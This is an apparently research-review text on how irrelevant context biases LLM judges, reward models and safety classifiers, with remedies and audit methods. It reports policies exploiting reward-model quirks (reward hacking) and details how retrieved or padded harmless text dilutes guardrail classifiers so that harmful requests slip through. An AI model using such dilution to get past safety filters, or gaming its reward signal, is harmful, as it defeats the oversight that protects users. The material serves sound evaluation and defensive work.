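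A judge can have a γ near zero and still be affected by the discussion. The formula has no term for an effect that any discussion would have regardless of its content, so it would miss a judge that scored more strictly whenever the prompt included other people's views. It also doesn't include whether the answer agrees with the six people, so it can't show whether a judge favours answers that do. Qwen's γ was near zero on one benchmark but +0.26 and +0.46 on the others.

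Guerra and colleagues also ran a positive control in which the four open models rated answers known to be right or wrong. Without the correct answer in the prompt, the judges gave right answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. With it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, but this test was very easy because the right answer being rated was identical to the one in the prompt. The judges rated the experimental answers without seeing a correct answer, so the smaller gap better indicates how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

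In some systems, the judges debate. In *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one model compared two answers, a critic challenged the verdict, and the first model decided whether to revise it. One test added a statement that most people favoured one of the answers. GPT-4o mini kept the same verdict despite the statement 74.6% of the time when it judged alone, but 66.7% of the time after one round of debate with a copy of itself. Further rounds did not fully reverse the drop.

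Debate may just make verdicts noisier, since the prompt encouraged the critic to disagree and the measure includes changes that would happen on a plain rerun. A design in which a final judge reads independent verdicts from several models did better, with consistency usually within about 2 percentage points of a single judge's.

### Scored reference answers and the layout of the rubric

Many judge prompts include an example answer that has already been scored. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested how such examples affect five judges that score answers from 1 to 5. When the example had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the answer they were judging a similar score.

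Differences in the examples' quality may explain this apparent anchoring. Li and colleagues had models write a new example for each score, so an example with a 2 was also a worse piece of writing than one with a 4. Attaching different scores to the same example would show how much the score itself matters.

Adding an example with full marks changed 35% to 49% of scores, depending on the judge and the dataset. The baseline had no example, so these figures combine the effect of the example with the effect of its score. Many of the changes were improvements. Examples with full marks brought the judges' scores closer to human scores than examples with lower scores did, as one would expect if a good example helps a judge understand the task.

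Li and colleagues also changed the rubric's layout without changing its meaning, by listing the scores from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or by replacing the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. These are specification choices, like the 2,430 combinations in Vaccaro's simulation, rather than added context. The new layouts changed 16% to 28% of GPT-4o's scores, and up to 52% of Qwen3-32B's in one test. Part of this is probably noise, because Li and colleagues ran the judges at a temperature of 0 but don't report how often scores changed when the same prompt was rerun. The new layouts also didn't consistently make the scores worse. Listing the scores from 5 down to 1 changed almost a quarter of GPT-4o's scores on one benchmark, but their rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584.

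## Irrelevant features in reward models

A reward model gives only a score, with no written verdict to inspect. How developers train the model largely determines which irrelevant features can change that score and when the change matters.

### Training on pairs of answers

Developers usually start from a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one score. For two answers to the same prompt, of which people preferred y₁ to y₂, the Bradley–Terry formula can be written as

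p = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and training minimises the loss −log p. Each step pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down, both with a force of 1 − p. The push is weak when the model already has the order right and strong when it has it wrong.

Now split the score into a part that depends on the answer and a part b that depends only on the prompt:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(x)

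r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂)

The loss does not depend on b(x), because the term has cancelled out. During training, the preferred answer's upward effect on b is exactly offset by the other answer's downward effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives a proof. If a leftover note in the prompt raises every answer's score equally, this kind of training neither rewards nor penalises the effect.

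Here is an invented example with two answers to one question:

| Effect of a stray note in the prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Chance that answer 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Adds 0.8 to both | 2.8 | 1.8 | 73% |
| Adds 0.2 to answer 1 and 1.7 to answer 2 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 38% |

In the second row, the note doesn't change the ranking, but it does affect other uses of the score. A filter that keeps training examples scoring above 2.5 would keep answer 1, which it would have dropped without the note. Answer 1 would also overtake an answer to a different question that scored 2.4 with no note in its prompt. In the third row, the note affects the answers' scores differently, and the ranking reverses.

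*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley–Terry score has no meaning as a probability, so a safety filter needs an extra calibration step. Calibrating from the score alone won't remove the note's effect, because a 2.8 maps to the same probability whether or not the note contributed 0.8 of it.

The term b cancels only when both answers share a prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require a shared prompt, and argues that comparing answers to different prompts can improve the labels. In such comparisons b doesn't cancel, so training could correct it if the data included stray notes. The same is true of reward models that learn to predict human ratings directly.

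### How a policy comes to exploit an irrelevant feature

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If a stock phrase raises the score, answers with that phrase become more common, even if nobody intended this and the phrase doesn't help the reader.

Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original policy π₀. The best policy under that penalty is

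π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

All else being equal, a feature that adds δ to the score therefore multiplies the odds of answers that contain it by exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the odds rise 20-fold, so a bias too small to matter in any one comparison can raise a phrase's frequency from 10% of answers to 69%.

A bonus that goes to every answer to a prompt has no such effect, since it cancels here too. The exception is training on whole conversations, where the policy's earlier replies become part of the prompt for later ones. The policy could then learn to write text that raises its later scores.

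In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model with several reward models and tracked both the predicted reward and the share of correct final answers. With one reward model, InfoRM, the two measures diverged sharply. Average accuracy on the benchmarks GSM8K and MATH fell from 66.9% before training to 48.0% after it, while the policy trained with a standard reward model reached 67.8%. Yet on fixed pairs of solutions, InfoRM had picked the right one almost as often as the standard model, 66.1% of the time against 67.9%.

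The InfoRM policy had started to write cut-off solutions with no final answer in the required box. Yang and colleagues think this may be because the reward models they used for comparison tended to give longer solutions lower scores. Some of the lost accuracy may come from formatting failures rather than worse mathematics. A test on fixed answers gave little warning of the drop, because the policy learned to write answers that the test didn't contain.

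### reWordBench

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested whether reward models keep their rankings when the wording changes but the right ranking doesn't. They started from RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and altered it in 28 ways. They tested seven reward models and three language models trained to choose between two answers, all near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. These are some of the results, in percentage points of accuracy:

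| Alteration | Median change | Range across ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Append a random Twitter handle | 0 | −2 to +9 |
| Add the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs | −3 | −20 to +22 |
| Add "# bad" to the better program and "# good" to the worse one | −60 | −86 to −35 |
| Quote the better answer above the question, with an instruction to ignore it | −13.5 | −43 to −3 |
| Quote it below the question, with the same instruction | −10 | −29 to +1 |

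In the two tests with code comments, adding the same comment to both programs shifted their scores about equally for most models, so the effect nearly cancelled out, while adding opposite comments reversed many of the rankings. Paraphrasing the question and both answers also lowered most models' results by 8 to 16 points.

The quoted-answer tests come closest to measuring leakage because they change only the prompt. Any effect of the prompt alone would add equally to both answers' scores and cancel when they are compared, so the lost accuracy must come from an interaction between the added text and the answers. One model's accuracy fell from 87% to 44%, below the 50% expected from random choice, so it had begun to favour the worse answer.

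But the added text was a copy of the better answer, which is very different from a stray note. A reward model might plausibly read the prompt as a reason to mark that answer down for repeating text it said to ignore. Wu and colleagues didn't run the obvious control, an unrelated passage of the same length in the same place. The test shows that text in the prompt can change a ranking, but it is a poor guide to how much an ordinary note would change one.

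They also found that some alterations with little effect on accuracy still changed the scores a great deal. This fits the cancellation result, because training on pairs constrains the difference between two scores but not their absolute level. A reward model can therefore look stable in a ranking test and still be unsafe to use with a fixed cut-off.

### Identity phrases

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one beginning "I am a woman." and the other "I am a man." A model trained on legal advice from Reddit preferred the "woman" copy about 90% of the time, where an unbiased model would average 50%.

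That figure shows how consistent the preference is but little about how strong it is, because even a tiny bonus decides a comparison between identical answers. Kumar and colleagues also added the phrases to answers of different quality. Accuracy fell by 9 points when the worse answer had the woman's phrase and the better one had the man's, and rose by 6 points when the phrases were swapped. They call the phrases query prefixes, but the phrases came at the start of the answers, so this too tests features of the answer.

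### JudgeBiasBench

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench to compare reward models with judges on the same biases. For most of the biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each pair of answers so that the worse one gained an irrelevant feature, such as an invented citation, and the better one lost it. For gender and race, the researchers added a sentence like "I am a woman." before the better answer. The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong.

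The published overall figures aren't comparable, since they average 12 biases for judges and nine for reward models. The last column here recalculates the judges' figures on the same nine:

| Grader | Length | Attractive formatting | Gender | Race | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (judge) | 11.2% | 22.1% | 10.3% | 12.7% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-8B (judge) | 41.2% | 22.4% | 21.7% | 29.5% | 20.8% |
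| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (reward model) | 12.5% | 22.2% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 30.8% | 40.4% | 33.5% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

Neither reward models nor LLM judges are clearly more robust to irrelevant features. The Skywork reward model did much better than Qwen3-8B as a judge, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to Skywork's larger and cleaner set of training pairs. Accuracy on the original pairs did not predict how stable a model's verdicts were. Two reward models both scored 83%, but one changed twice as many of its correct verdicts as the other.

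Counting only the verdicts that changed from right to wrong exaggerates the damage, because others changed from wrong to right. In a second Skywork model, built on Llama, 288 verdicts became wrong and 243 became right, a net accuracy loss of 1.5 percentage points on 3,004 pairs. The Tulu model still did substantially worse, with a net loss of 12.9 points.

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues doesn't quite support their conclusion that reward models are especially prone to gender and race bias. Only the better answer had an identity phrase, and stating the assistant's race before answering a question about decimals makes the answer slightly worse. Testing a neutral opening such as "I am at home." would have shown how much of the effect came from the oddness of an irrelevant opening.

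Their remedy for reward models adds more bad answers to the training data, written by GPT-4o to contain subtle errors and a prominent irrelevant feature. The reward model learns to score the good answer above all of them at once. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base, the share of correct verdicts that became wrong fell from 33.3% to 12.2%. Most of the gain came from the new data, since adding it to the ordinary training method gave 14.4%. Similar data also helped a judge. Accuracy on other benchmarks changed little, except for a 2.6-point fall on one.

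However, this training may have overcorrected. Afterward, the reward model was right on 75.5% of the original pairs and 80.5% of the altered ones, whereas a model that ignored the irrelevant features should do about equally well on both. In the added training answers and most of the benchmark, the irrelevant feature appears on the worse answer, so a model could do well by learning to penalize citations or confident wording. Testing the model on pairs where the better answer has the feature would show whether it learned to do this.

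### Crome

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to avoid this problem with a method called Crome, which doesn't need a list of irrelevant features. It works as follows:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse and to change as little else as possible. The original and the rewrite form a training pair with a known winner.
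3. The method takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, and attaches each pair to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the correct result is a tie.
4. A filter keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. The reward model trains on the original and new pairs together.

Suppose one answer explains correctly why the sky is blue and its rewrite blames reflections from the sea. As answers to "Why is the sky blue?", the first should win. As answers to "How long should I boil an egg?", they should tie, even if one is longer or better formatted. For a tie, the loss is

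−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the gap between the scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when d = 0, and rises to 1.13 when d = 2. The third step thus teaches the model to give no credit for whatever differences remain once quality is beside the point.

With Gemma 2 9B as the base, Crome raised a Bradley–Terry reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%, compared with 83.5% for an earlier method, RRM. Crome's largest gain over RRM was on safety questions, but it did slightly worse on the hardest chat questions.

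Srivastava and colleagues also rebuilt reWordBench, which Wu's team hadn't released. In one comparison, using models that see both answers together, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 60.0% with ordinary training, from 82.5% to 64.7% with RRM and from 85.2% to 67.9% with Crome. Crome's drop was about three points smaller than ordinary training's but only about half a point smaller than RRM's, so its lead over RRM comes mostly from a higher starting point.

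Crome also did better at choosing answers. When each reward model picked the best of 32 candidates, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and the ordinary model's in 22%, with ties in the rest.

### CausalRM

Yang and colleagues change the inside of the reward model instead of its training data. Their method, CausalRM, has these steps:

1. The language model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation.
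2. An encoder compresses this into two shorter lists, one for what matters to the reward and one for everything else.
3. The score comes from the first list alone, and the model learns it with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. A penalty limits how much information that list can hold.
4. A second scorer tries to predict people's preferences from the other list. Training improves this scorer but reverses its signal to the encoder, which learns to remove anything that helps it.
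5. A decoder has to rebuild the original representation from both lists, so the encoder can't simply throw information away.

The fourth step may not help. If people in the training data tend to prefer short answers, length predicts their preferences, so the reversed signal pushes length out of the list meant for irrelevant features. Only the limit on the first list then counteracts this push.

The method nevertheless raised accuracy on pairs of mathematics solutions from 67.9% to 70.1% on familiar benchmarks and from 83.0% to 85.6% on unfamiliar ones. Policies trained with it solved 74.0% of the GSM8K and MATH problems on average, compared with 67.8% for the standard reward model. Its scores also varied much less with the length of the solution. They varied more when the reversed signal was removed, so that step seems to contribute.

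In another test, Yang and colleagues added a misleading cue to the training data by opening 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the others with the phrase "Sure, here is the response:". In the test data, they added the phrase to answers at random. The standard reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than when it was trained on clean data, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

As a positive control, they also changed correct final answers to wrong ones and left the rest of each solution alone. CausalRM lowered the solution's score 86% of the time, compared with 65% for the standard model.

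### Stray text in the prompt

There is little evidence on how stray prompt text affects reward models. JudgeBiasBench includes two cues from outside the answers: a claim about what most people prefer and a phrase inserted between the two answers. It marks both as not applicable to reward models because a reward model scores one answer at a time, so "response 2" would refer to nothing. A prompt could still include a note about an answer's author or earlier score, but none of these studies tests one.

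Crome's tests on reWordBench include some added text, but its training doesn't target the prompt. Both answers in a tied pair share the same unrelated question, so any effect of the prompt alone cancels there too. CausalRM could in principle put a stray note in its second list, and the limit on the first list provides some pressure to do so. Yang and colleagues tested only the answer's length and opening phrase.

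The most direct evidence for a remedy comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained a reward model on human ratings with an added penalty:

penalty = α × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Here y′ is a paraphrase of the answer y, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty also reduced the damage from quoting the better answer above the question, although training included no similar alteration. Across all the alterations, the loss of accuracy on hard chat questions shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. The penalty compares scores directly, so a version that compared prompts with and without a stray note would also penalise a shift shared by every answer. Wu and colleagues briefly tried paraphrasing prompts, which worked less well, but they didn't try adding notes.

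An auditor can fill this gap cheaply. The test scores two answers to the same prompt, with the note and with matched filler. If the note changes the scores by Δ₁ and Δ₂, then

shared shift = (Δ₁ + Δ₂) / 2

interaction = Δ₁ − Δ₂

In the third row of the invented example, the shared shift is 0.95 and the interaction is −1.5. The shared shift matters for cut-offs and comparisons across prompts, but an audit that reports only ranking accuracy would miss it. The interaction affects rankings and policy training.

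## Harmless documents in the input of safety classifiers

A safety classifier compares each text's score with a fixed cut-off, so a shift in scores can change a verdict between "safe" and "unsafe" even if it would leave a reward model's rankings unchanged.

### How the documents get there

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's request and adds them to the prompt. If the safety classifier receives the whole prompt, it reads these passages too. According to *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, a page in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, this normally happens unless the developer puts tags around the parts to check. AWS suggests that developers may need to tag only the user's query when the search results come from trusted sources.

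Safety classifiers sometimes need context beyond the text they are checking. The classifier in *GLiGuard* (2026) reads each prompt alone and misses some requests that are harmful only given the earlier conversation. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a check for invented facts that needs the source documents.

Context that makes a classifier more lenient causes it to miss more harmful text but wrongly block less harmless text.

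### Five classifiers and 6,795 harmful requests

*RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), later revised as *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, provides the most direct evidence. It tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, prompted to act as classifiers. Each model judged 6,795 harmful requests twice, once on their own and once with five Wikipedia passages found by keyword search. The verdict changed for 10.9% of requests on average, with rates ranging from about 3% to 24% across the models. Llama Guard 4, the newest of the three Llama Guard versions, had the highest rate.

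For the test of verdicts on responses, eight language models answered the requests with the passages in the prompt, producing 54,179 responses. The classifiers then judged each response with and without the passages. On average, 8.4% of verdicts changed, ranging from 5% to 15%. GPT-oss-20B had the second-lowest rate of changed verdicts on requests but the highest on responses, so an auditor can't use one result to predict the other.

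Most flips undid a correct verdict. Every request was harmful, so any change to "safe" was a mistake, and She and colleagues put the share of such changes at 72%. The share of harmful requests that the classifiers missed rose by 7.3 points. Combining this with the flip rate gives, for every 100 harmful requests,

newly missed = (10.9 + 7.3) / 2 = 9.1

newly caught = (10.9 − 7.3) / 2 = 1.8

On these figures, 83% of the flips were mistakes. The 72% figure is probably lower because it weights each classifier equally, regardless of how often its verdicts flipped.

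The responses had no known correct labels, so the researchers hand-labelled 200 whose verdicts had flipped, 40 for each classifier. In 127 of them (64%), the verdict had changed from right to wrong. Such labels carry some uncertainty. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared three safety classifiers on the same responses and found Cohen's kappa values of 0.47 to 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions about fraud, one classifier flagged 0.2% of responses and another flagged 16.2%.

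Some of the passages may also have been harmful or relevant. Indira Saravanan and Fraser built a benchmark of 987 harmful questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. But a dangerous passage should make a classifier more likely to flag content, so it wouldn't explain the extra misses. For responses, the classifiers' unsafe categories included misinformation, so a passage that contradicted a response would be relevant evidence.

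### What changes the flip rate

One passage was enough to cause most of the flips. Adding more, up to ten, raised the flip rate only slightly for most classifiers. The largest increase on responses was for GPT-oss-20B, from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight.

The relevance of the retrieved passages had a modest effect on flips. When She et al. replaced them with random passages, flips on requests fell for three classifiers and rose for the other two. On responses, random passages lowered the flip rate by 1.4 to 2.6 points for four of the five classifiers. Using a different search method, Contriever, also lowered most flip rates, but a substantial number of flips remained.

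How often a classifier changed its verdict also depended on which model wrote the response. Llama Guard 2 and 4 changed their verdicts least often on responses from Google's Gemma 7B, while GPT-oss-20B changed its verdicts most often on those responses. An auditor should therefore test a response classifier on text from the chatbot it will screen.

### A pull towards "safe"

She and colleagues repeated the test on 1,569 harmless requests, and about 14% of verdicts changed. By flip rate alone, the classifiers look slightly worse here than on harmful requests. But most of these flips were corrections:

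| Text judged | Flip rate | Main direction | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10.9% | To "safe" | New mistake |
| Harmless requests | About 14% | To "safe" | Correction |
| Responses to harmful requests | 8.4% | No clear direction | New mistake |

The simplest explanation is that harmless passages make classifiers more lenient towards any request. Suppose a classifier answers "unsafe" whenever

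margin = score for "unsafe" − score for "safe"

is above zero. If the passages lower every margin, some harmful requests slip below zero, and so do some harmless ones that the classifier had wrongly blocked. The flip rate adds the mistakes and the corrections together, which hides their common direction.

The harmless documents clearly shift verdicts in one direction for requests, but not for responses. In the hand-labelled sample of responses, 46.5% of the flips went from "safe" to "unsafe", close to an even split.

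Alternatively, the passages may distract the classifier and make its verdicts more random. On harmless requests, randomness would produce more mistakes than corrections unless the classifier had been blocking over half of them. Some classifiers here may have been blocking that many, because both sets of harmless requests came from benchmarks whose requests were designed to sound alarming. These results therefore don't rule out distraction.

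### How much could be noise

She and colleagues ran each prompt once at a temperature of 0 and didn't measure how often verdicts flip when the same prompt is rerun. Since identical prompts can get different verdicts even at that setting, part of the 10.9% may be noise, and the lowest flip rate, about 3%, could be entirely noise.

But noise can't explain why new misses outnumbered new catches five to one, so the 7.3-point net rise is better evidence of leakage than the flip rate. For responses, there were 127 new mistakes and 73 corrections, and chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 1,000 samples. The passages probably made verdicts on responses worse, but we can't say by how much without reruns.

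### Newer classifiers and longer documents

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested 13 classifiers, two of them in both strict and loose modes. They placed a short harmful or harmless text inside Wikipedia passages and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. On average, the share of harmful texts caught fell from 73% to 23%. Here are six of the 15 results:

| Classifier | Harmful caught, 250 words | Harmful caught, 1,000 words | Harmful caught, 32,000 words | Harmless passed, 250 words | Harmless passed, 32,000 words |
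|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 33.5% | 84.8% | 95.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 25.1% | 7.3% | 92.6% | 98.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

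At 32,000 words, ShieldGemma classified everything as safe. Four of the 15 set-ups often gave unreadable verdicts at that length, which the study counted as errors. In each of the other 11, the share of harmless texts classified as safe rose, from 87% to 95% on average. If the verdicts had only become more random, that share would have fallen, so this is the best evidence that harmless text in the input makes classifiers more likely to answer "safe".

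The measured effect of harmless documents may be exaggerated, because the researchers removed any passage that a set of classifiers had flagged as unsafe. The remaining filler therefore looked safer than a real document collection, which would contain some passages that look unsafe. Filler from real conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia also reduced detection, by 33 to 41 points on average across six classifiers.

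When the same space was filled with copies of the harmful text instead of harmless filler, detection fell by 18 points rather than 51, so most of the loss came from harmless text diluting the harmful text, not from length. Measurements inside six classifiers fit this explanation. As the filler grew, the weight the classifiers gave to the harmful text when choosing a verdict fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level, and the margin for "unsafe" shrank.

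These results seem to conflict with She and colleagues' finding that extra passages hardly matter. Position may explain some of the difference, since the template used by She and colleagues always put the request after the passages, while Chen's team often put the harmful text in the middle, where classifiers were more likely to miss it. Length may also contribute, since ten passages are far shorter than 32,000 words.

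The studies also disagree about the effect of relevance. In *LongGuard*, filler on the same topic as the harmful text reduced detection 2 to 4 points less than random filler did. Chen's team call this a priming effect and suggest that related text keeps the idea of risk active, but they didn't test that explanation.

Very short additions have a much smaller effect. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, added neutral sentences such as "The capital of France is Paris." to harmful responses as a control. Across five classifiers, at least one of three such sentences changed the verdict to harmless for 0.7% to 5.7% of the responses. They also found that some kinds of wording appear almost exclusively with harmless labels in common training datasets, and that classifiers can learn this association. Encyclopedic prose might be similarly associated with harmless labels,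 which would add to the effect of dilution.

### More reasoning, and an instruction to ignore the documents

She and her colleagues tried two general remedies. Raising GPT-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on responses. This remedy was unreliable for GPT-oss-20B, which ran out of tokens before giving a verdict in about 20% of cases.

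The other remedy was a prompt telling the classifier to ignore any retrieved passages and judge only the user's request or the chatbot's response. It lowered the flip rate for three of the five classifiers on requests and for all five on responses. But for four of the five classifiers on requests, it raised the share of flips that turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

A remedy like this can lower the flip rate and still make the classifier miss more harmful requests overall. Suppose it cuts flips from 10% to 8% of harmful requests but raises the share of flips that are mistakes from 70% to 85%. New misses fall only from 7.0 to 6.8 per 100 harmful requests, while new catches fall from 3.0 to 1.2. The net loss, new misses minus new catches, grows from 4.0 to 5.6.

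### What this means for a million requests a day

Suppose a service attaches documents to a million requests a day, of which 1% are harmful and 5% are harmless but sound alarming. She and colleagues' averages supply the first two flip rates below. They didn't test ordinary requests, so the third is an assumption:

| Kind of request | Requests a day | Flip rate | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
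| Harmful | 10,000 | 10.9% | 1,090 |
| Harmless but alarming | 50,000 | 14% | 7,000 |
| Ordinary | 940,000 | 0.1% | 940 |

Only 0.9% of verdicts change, and nearly nine in ten of the changes are on harmless requests. The classifier misses about 910 harmful requests that it used to catch and catches 180 that it used to miss, so 730 more get through each day. If 70% of the changes on harmless requests are corrections, the service also blocks about 3,200 fewer harmless requests. In that case, overall accuracy rises by about a quarter of a point and users complain less, even though the classifier has become worse at its main job of catching harmful requests.

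The number of extra misses depends heavily on the share of requests that are harmful. Chen's team used ToxicChat, a benchmark of real messages to chatbots, where 7.1% of the messages are unsafe. At that rate, about 5,200 more harmful requests would get through each day.

A harmful request that the classifier misses does not always lead to a harmful answer, because the chatbot may refuse or fail to answer it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured how often five chatbot models correctly answered harmful questions. The models did so 6% to 26% of the time with no documents, 0.3% to 3% with random harmless documents, and 41% to 91% when a document contained the answer. Missed requests are therefore most dangerous when the document collection contains dangerous information.

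A random sample of traffic is a poor way to find this problem, because a thousand requests would include only about ten harmful ones, and about one of those verdicts would change. A separate set of about 150 independent harmful requests would give an 80% chance of detecting a 7.3-point rise in misses, according to the sample-size formula for a net shift. Finding that many in random traffic would mean sorting through about 15,000 requests.

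## Reducing leakage and checking that the remedy works

The surest remedy for leakage is to keep irrelevant text out of the prompt. Other remedies leave the text in and are meant to limit its effect, which makes them harder to get right and to check.

### Remove the cue

A developer can remove most cues by building the prompt from a short list of permitted fields instead of sending the whole dataset row. This keeps names, dates, earlier scores and notes about consequences from reaching the judge. Each item also needs a fresh call, because earlier verdicts in the same conversation are context too, as Temkit's test showed.

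Telling a model to disregard what it has read is a poor substitute. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision came in eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither. They measured how far the log odds of "yes" moved from the blinded answer:

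| What the model received | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| The same, with an instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| The same, asking what it would decide if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The full version, then a redacted one in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| The redacted version in a fresh call | 0 | 0 |

A distance of 1.34 multiplies or divides the odds of "yes" by about 4. The last row is zero by definition because its prompt is the blinded one.

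The instructions failed less badly than these distances suggest. Differences between racial groups and between men and women mostly shrank, and they were no longer significant when the redacted text was in the same conversation. The blinded prompts apparently lacked the extra instructions, so some of the added distance may come from the instructions themselves, but an instruction that moves answers further than the cue did is still a poor remedy.

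Code should remove the irrelevant context, because models do so unreliably. Christian and Mazor had models write redacted prompts for fresh copies of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left in gendered pronouns a third of the time, and Qwen 78% of the time. To check the code, an auditor can add an invented author's name to the dataset and search the saved requests for it.

Removing labels also works in debates between models. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had copies of one model answer a question, then reconsider after seeing their own answer and another copy's, each labelled with its source. Neither answer deserved more trust on average, since both came from the same model. But when the two answers differed, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model adopted the other copy's answer more often than it kept its own, by 61 percentage points on MMLU,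 a test of general knowledge. Without the labels, the gap was 2 points.

Some context can't be removed. A judge can't check a summary without its source, and a safety classifier may need the earlier messages to understand the last one. The cue can also be part of the answer, as when a student mentions her age to make a point, and cutting it would change what the judge grades. The developer can still narrow the context, for example by passing on the definition of a slang term but not the name of the person who supplied it.

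### Average over swapped values

Some cues have to take one value or another. One of two answers must come first, for instance, and a template may require a role for the writer. The developer can then run the judge with each value and average the results. Here is an invented example with two answers and two author labels:

| | No label | "Expert" | "Student" | Average of the two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
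| Answer A | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Answer B | 6.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

Averaging an answer's scores under the "expert" and "student" labels gives a result that doesn't depend on who really wrote it. This would stop an expert's answer from beating an equally good one by a student because of the label. But averaging removes the labels' effect only if they push the score equally far in opposite directions. If "expert" raises answer A by more than "student" lowers it, answer A can win after averaging even though answer B was slightly ahead without labels. Averaging also doesn't remove the effect of cues that are the same in both prompts, and it doubles the number of calls.

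When a judge compares two answers in both orders, the result can depend on how the two runs are combined. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better in one order and a 40% chance in the other. The average is 65%, so A wins. Many pipelines instead declare a tie whenever the two verdicts differ, which ignores that the judge favored A much more strongly in the first run than it favored B in the second.

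### Grade with and without the context

If context is useful for some answers and misleading for others, the developer can grade each answer with and without it and send disagreements to a person. In the invented audit of an expert label, 12% of verdicts changed, so a person would read 120 of every 1,000 answers. More than half of those disagreements might be noise, since 7% of verdicts changed on a plain rerun. Taking the majority verdict from three runs of each version would reduce false alarms. The person should grade the answer before seeing the context, because it may sway them too.

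This method misses errors when the judge gives the same wrong verdict with and without the context, so the person should also read a random sample of the verdicts that agreed.

### Panels of judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several models, usually by majority vote, in the hope that their errors will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

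Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth by dividing the number of judges, k, by the design effect, with φ as the average correlation between two judges' errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The total can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, however many similar judges join the panel. Choosing one model per developer didn't help, because judges from different developers shared nearly as many mistakes as judges from the same developer.

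The nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and a predicted 94% if its judges had been independent. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so a pipeline that sends only split votes to a person would miss those errors.

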